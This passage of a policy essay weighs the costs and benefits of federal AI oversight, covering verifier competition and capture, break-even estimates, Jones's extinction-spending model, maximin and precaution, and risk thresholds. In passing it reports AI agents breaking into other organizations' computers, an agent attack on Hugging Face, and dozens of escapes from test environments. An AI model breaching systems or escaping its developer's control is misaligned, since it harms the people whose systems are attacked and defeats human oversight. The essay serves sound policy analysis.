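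The levels can also help lawmakers decide what to fund. METR's six days at OpenAI cost the company little and answered a narrow question. To find out whether a company was hiding dangerous results, an agency would need Level 3 or 4 methods, which don't exist yet. Funding research on those methods may at first do more good than funding more Level 1 audits of companies already audited at that level.

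### Who should choose the verifier

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that the government should set the level of safety it wants and let private bodies compete to find the best ways to measure it. Government standards for AI tests could be out of date before officials finished writing them, while a verifier with a better method could win business at once. The act requires each license applicant to explain how its methods will stay current, and it provides for canceling licenses when methods become obsolete.

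Competition produces better tests only if the customers, here the AI companies, want them, and Gujarat's polluting plants did not. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group that supports federal legislation, objects to letting companies choose their verifiers. It called Trahan and Obernolte's June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower limits on state law and stronger federal powers. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the institute's researcher Charlie Bullock called the July act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though he noted that it had flaws.

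The Center for Democracy and Technology is concerned about capture, since assessors who depend on AI companies for work may come to see the risks as the companies do. The act offers some protection because verifiers must disclose their funding, and GAO would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry. But the July text sets no limit on how often a company can change verifiers, so a verifier that wrote a harsh report could lose one of very few possible customers.

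Congress could keep competing verifiers but stop companies from choosing their own by following Gujarat's model of assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. Each assignment would last two or three years. Verifiers would compete for the agency's approval. This would add little cost, because the companies would pay either way. But the agency would need enough expertise to tell good verifiers from poor ones, which a poorly funded office may lack.

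### The fear of slowing development

Companies and their trade groups object less to oversight itself than to its cost and the number of regulators. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel at which CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that differing state rules burden small businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state. He wants one national standard. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a federal law could provide one by matching the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states handle matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

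Schruers's point about small businesses is a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act, whose audits and verifiers would apply only to companies that spend billions, but a stronger one to broad state laws. David Sacks's warning that slower approvals help Chinese rivals applies to charters and pauses but hardly to the verification system, because a company wouldn't have to wait for its verifier before releasing a model.

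That saves companies almost all the cost of delay, but it limits the benefit. If a company released a new model the day after its verifier reported, the next scheduled report could be six months away. The Under Secretary could order an earlier one, and the verifier would have to say so if it learned that its last finding no longer held. For a model that people can misuse within hours of release, or whose weights the company publishes, an assessment after release may come too late. A narrower rule could require a review before release only when a company's own tests show that a model has crossed one of its most serious thresholds. Most releases would then go ahead without delay, and only the few models for which a mistake would do the most harm would have to wait.

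## Estimates that set the costs against the benefits

Regulators in other fields decide whether a rule is worthwhile by estimating its costs and benefits in dollars and comparing them. For AI oversight, the benefits are harder to estimate than the costs because nobody knows how likely a disaster is or how much an agency would reduce that risk. Analysts therefore usually start with the cost and calculate the smallest benefit that would justify it.

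### Harm in dollars

To compare deaths with budgets, economists use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. American agencies use figures of about $10 million or more (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At $10 million per death, an accident that killed 50 people would do $500 million of harm. A pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, would do about $13 trillion.

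Analysts also discount future dollars, counting them as worth less than today's. A $100 billion disaster ten years away counts as about $91 billion at a discount rate of 1 percent a year and $51 billion at 7 percent. If the disaster is 50 years away, the figures are $61 billion and about $3 billion. The rate matters here because an agency would pay for hiring and test development years before it prevented much harm.

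When the probability of harm is unknown, a regulator can divide a rule's yearly cost by the harm from one disaster to find the break-even reduction in yearly risk. Officials then have to judge only whether the rule would probably reduce the risk by more than that.

### Four factors in the marginal benefit

An agency prevents a disaster only if the company has missed a danger, the agency finds it and there is still time to act. The yearly benefit of adding an agency is therefore the product of four numbers:

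- the chance that self-management misses a danger that would cause the harm
- the chance that the agency detects what the company missed
- the chance that it can act in time
- the size of the harm

Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion in harm and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year without the agency. If the agency cut that risk by 20 percent, the yearly chance would fall to 0.8 percent, which would reduce expected harm by $200 million a year.

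The second number is easy to overestimate, because it covers only dangers the company missed. The third depends on the kind of failure. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted a few days, while the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal went unnoticed for almost eight weeks. The third number might also be very low if the agency could only ask a company to stop.

The formula assumes that the company is just as careful once the agency exists. If the company became less careful and missed dangers 1.2 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the benefit would fall from $200 million to $40 million. If the prospect of inspection made it more careful and it missed only 0.8 percent, the benefit would rise to $360 million. In this example, changing the company's miss rate by one fifth changes the benefit by $160 million, which is four fifths of the original estimate.

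### A worked example

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that an agency costs $100 million a year, the amount the June draft in Congress would have given CAISI, and that companies spend another $50 million complying, for a total of $150 million. The last column adds the cost of a delay, explained below.

| Harm from one event | Events oversight must prevent each year, at $150 million | The same, with a delay that costs $411 million |
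|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.15, or one every 7 years | 0.56, or one every 2 years |
| $10 billion | 0.015, or one every 67 years | 0.056, or one every 18 years |
| $100 billion | 0.0015, or one every 667 years | 0.0056, or one every 178 years |

The first row requires the agency to prevent a $1 billion incident every seven years. That is hard to argue from the record, because no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has done that much damage. The third row requires the agency to cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.15 percentage points. That looks much easier, but it depends on how large the risk is under self-management. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, even a perfect agency would fall short. If it is 1 percent, the agency has to remove about a seventh of the risk.

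If the agency's review delayed a product that brings in $5 billion a year by 30 days each year, the company would lose 30/365 of that revenue, or about $411 million. Total costs would rise to $561 million, almost three quarters of it from the delay. If five companies each lost 30 days on a product of that size, they would lose more than $2 billion in total, and the agency's own budget would hardly affect the result.

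Whether companies have to wait therefore matters more than how many inspectors the agency hires. The narrower rule, which makes only models that cross the most serious thresholds wait for a review, would avoid most of this cost. If it delayed one such product in ten, the average cost would be $41 million.

### Why lost revenue is not lost welfare

The $411 million is the company's lost revenue, which differs from the loss to society. Customers who can't buy the product keep their money, and some spend it with a rival, whose gain offsets part of the company's loss. A government that counts only its own citizens' welfare would not count a foreign rival's gain. The company also saves the cost of the computing power needed to serve those customers.

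Suppose customers would value the product at $8 billion a year and pay $5 billion for it, and the company would spend $2 billion a year running it. The product would then create $6 billion a year of net value, split equally between the customers and the company. If customers had no alternative, a 30-day delay would cost society about $493 million, more than the lost revenue. If they could keep using an older model that creates $5 billion a year of net value, the delay would cost only about $82 million, and the agency's total cost would be $232 million a year rather than $561 million.

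For most office software the second case is more accurate, because last month's model still works. For a model that speeds up the discovery of medicines, revenue could seriously understate the cost of delay. If AI would eventually prevent 30,000 American deaths a year and an agency delayed that by a month, about 2,500 more people would die, a loss of $25 billion at $10 million per life. Holding back one company's model for a month would probably delay medicine by much less than a month, but anyone who uses the $10 million figure to count the benefits of oversight should also use it to count the costs.

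### How much to spend on preventing extinction

Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's economic output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average annual output per person, about $85,000.

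His model asks how much people would choose to spend on reducing a single, one-time risk of extinction, if they cared only about their own lives. A simplified version multiplies three numbers:

1. **Effectiveness of spending.** Jones assumes that raising the spending by 1 percent lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its level.
2. **Size of the risk.** He takes 1 percent over the next two decades.
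3. **Value of the life at stake.** The average American's remaining life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption.

The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 0.018, so spending about 1.8 percent of economic output (GDP) a year would be justified.

The full model allows for spending that becomes less effective as it grows. In its baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

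| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also examines when the best amount to spend is zero. In the baseline, by his approximation, the first dollar of spending buys about $3 of safety. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, that dollar would buy only 30 cents of safety, so it would be better to spend nothing. He ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk at random from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other uncertain inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was zero in about a third of them and at least 1 percent in 65 percent.

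The spread of these results comes from ranges Jones chose, since nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, so his 1 percent is low by comparison. But the model takes the arrival of AI as given and counts only money as a cost, so it leaves out any benefits that safety measures would delay. In earlier work, Jones found that people might accept quite large risks if AI also lengthened their lives.

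The paper also doesn't evaluate an oversight agency. Its "mitigation" could be research, security or anything else that lowers the risk, and Jones ends by asking which policies would be best, including a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 2,000 times the $150 million in the worked example. An agency that had trouble hiring 200 qualified testers couldn't use that much money. The estimate is a good argument that total spending on AI safety is too low, but a weaker argument for spending more through an agency.

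On Jones's values, if extinction would cost 340 million Americans $10 million each, spending $150 million a year on the agency for ten years would pay for itself by lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2 million. Almost any plausible effect on the risk, good or bad, would therefore outweigh the agency's cost. The agency might raise the risk by more than 1 in 2 million if it made companies complacent, or held back careful companies while reckless ones abroad went ahead. For harms this large, the result depends on whether the agency would do more good than harm, and its cost hardly matters.

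The official estimates for California's privacy rules and the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports don't cover how much either measure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so a break-even calculation can use them only for costs.

### What the public would give up

Surveys could in principle show how much people value extra safety. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. He cites the figure to support his proposal for an industry-run regulator under government supervision.

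A result that lopsided suggests that voters would accept some delay, but it doesn't show how much. People who agree to "slower progress" may be thinking of a month or a decade. They may also be comparing regulation with no safety work at all, rather than with what companies already do.

To get a number for a cost-benefit analysis, a survey would have to describe a specific reduction in risk, offer it to different people at different prices, and count how many said yes at each price. The prices could be low, since the $150 million in the worked example is about 44 cents a year for each American, and $561 million is about $1.65. Most people would probably agree to pay that for a meaningful fall in the risk of disaster. But few could say how much a fall from 1 percent to 0.8 percent was worth to them, and people often give similar answers for small and large reductions in the same risk.

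### Deciding without a probability

Some scholars doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe. Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, traces the distinction to John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, who each drew it in 1921. A legislator who wants to know whether a model not yet trained will escape its developer's control faces something closer to uncertainty than to the risk a casino faces.

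Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that legislators should act despite the uncertainty. He favors the maximin rule, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks people can roughly estimate the odds of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps and looking for precedents for each. The steps are that AI becomes far more capable than people, that its aims conflict with theirs, and that the conflict ends in extinction. If the chances of these steps were 50, 20 and 10 percent, the overall chance would be 1 percent. But if each guess could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the errors would compound, and the overall chance could be anywhere from about 0.1 percent to 8 percent.

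Maximin also provides limited support for an agency. An agency that works beside companies would make a disaster less likely without ruling it out, so the worst outcome with an agency is a disaster plus the agency's budget, which is slightly worse than a disaster alone. Applied strictly, the rule favors a ban or a long pause, since only those might remove the worst outcome. Tokson's version is looser, because he would accept regulation that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. But applying his version requires judging whether an agency would reduce that risk, which a cost-benefit analysis also has to do.

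In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to leave people worse off. He makes an exception where the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then often recommend the same thing. In the earlier *The Paralyzing Principle*, he objects to the precautionary principle, the idea that officials should act against a serious threat without waiting for proof. He argues that every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so guarding against all of them rules out every option. For example, holding back a model that finds software flaws keeps it from criminals but also from the people who would repair those flaws.

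Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists don't agree on its probability. If they are right, that duty still wouldn't determine whether a legislature should create an agency, fund safety research or tighten liability, or how much it should spend on any of them.

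### The case against regulating now

In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) called it infeasible to regulate dangerous kinds of AI. He warned that holding the technology back would strengthen the world's worst governments, because AI is so important to military power, and wanted governments to support AI that would not endanger people. His 2022 chapter, *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, argues that regulators can't tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the threats are neither imminent nor probable. It adds that national rules might help hostile countries, and that international rules would fail because nobody could verify what research goes on inside another country. The chapter instead proposes subsidies for safe AI, which would also build up knowledge of the dangers.

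The first of these arguments has weakened since 2022. An oversight agency would examine particular models, and it wouldn't need to predict which research was dangerous before demanding a report on an AI agent that had broken into another organization's computers. Those break-ins show that some warning signs are visible, though not that extinction is likely.

The argument about foreign rivals is harder to answer. In the worked example, oversight has to lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.15 percentage points to cover its cost. If it also slowed American companies enough for a less careful foreign developer to take the lead, and that raised the chance of disaster by 0.15 points or more, the gain would disappear. How likely this is depends mostly on how long oversight delays releases. Inspections and incident reports that never hold up a release would give a rival almost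 no advantage, while a licensing system with a long queue could give it an advantage of months. Subsidies for safety research would avoid the problem, but they wouldn't reveal what companies do with the results. A government could pay for both subsidies and oversight.

A related argument is that lawmakers should wait for better evidence. Lawfare, which published Tokson's essay, has also published the argument that premature regulation does more damage than continued study. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, and cites regulatory capture as one reason. Bad rules can outlast the problem they were written for, which is a good reason to give a new agency an expiry date.

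Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from being gathered. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are difficult to study in a laboratory. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful missions were one reason engineers neglected the warnings before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues therefore want regulators to start with rules that produce evidence. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, though an argument can be sound even when the people making it stand to benefit.

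In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, and called for an approach based on evidence and science. Two years later, after dozens of escapes from test environments, he released recommendations that included a power to shut models down. No known disaster occurred while he waited for evidence, but much of the evidence he got came from companies that chose to disclose their failures.

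A break-even calculation leaves out the value of the evidence an agency gathers. Suppose there is a one in four chance that companies' hidden failures are bad enough for strict rules to save $1 billion a year over the next ten years. Three years of inspections at $150 million a year would cost $450 million and might show whether the failures are that bad. If the inspections gave a reliable answer, the expected savings over the remaining seven years would be 25 percent of $7 billion, or $1.75 billion, even if the inspectors prevented no failures. An agency that published no findings, or inspected only paperwork, would lose most of this benefit.

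### Two tests for acceptable risk

An agency's staff need a rule for deciding when a model is safe enough. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare the rules other industries use, some of which are numerical. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

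Between those two levels, British operators have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable," a standard also used in safety cases for oil platforms. An operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. For example, a safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1 to 0.08 percent would be worth $20 million. A company that only balanced costs against benefits would refuse to pay $25 million for it, but the British rule would probably require the company to pay.

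In principle, this rule requires the same missing probabilities, but an agency can proceed without them by comparing companies. If one company already uses a safeguard, an inspector can ask a rival why it isn't practicable there too. The rule could discourage companies from inventing expensive safeguards if they feared that everyone would have to adopt them.

The FRONTIER Act's test weighs a model's total expected benefits against its total catastrophic risk, so a company could pass it while leaving out a cheap safeguard. The model in the earlier example would pass with $30 billion in expected benefits and a 2 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A $100 million safeguard that halved that chance would save an expected $10 billion. The British rule would require the safeguard, but the model would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without it.

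The test is also weak for the smallest catastrophes the act covers, which may kill just over 50 people. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, so the $30 billion model would pass a simple comparison even if it were certain to contribute to them. Few verifiers would approve such a model, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan doesn't require them to count lives this way. But the act sets no other method for comparing deaths with economic benefits, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

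Part of the act's definition suits marginal analysis well, because a model's help in building a weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available." A verifier who found that a model explained a dangerous technique would have to check whether older models or published papers explained it equally well, as Anthropic did after the government ordered it to withdraw Fable 5.

Congress could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum level of risk that no benefit could justify exceeding, and requiring reasonably practicable safeguards below it. Koessler and colleagues warn that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle a decision alone. They would use a ceiling mainly to help set thresholds for model capabilities, which are easier to test. They also warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They regard regulators as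 the most legitimate judges of how much risk the public should bear.
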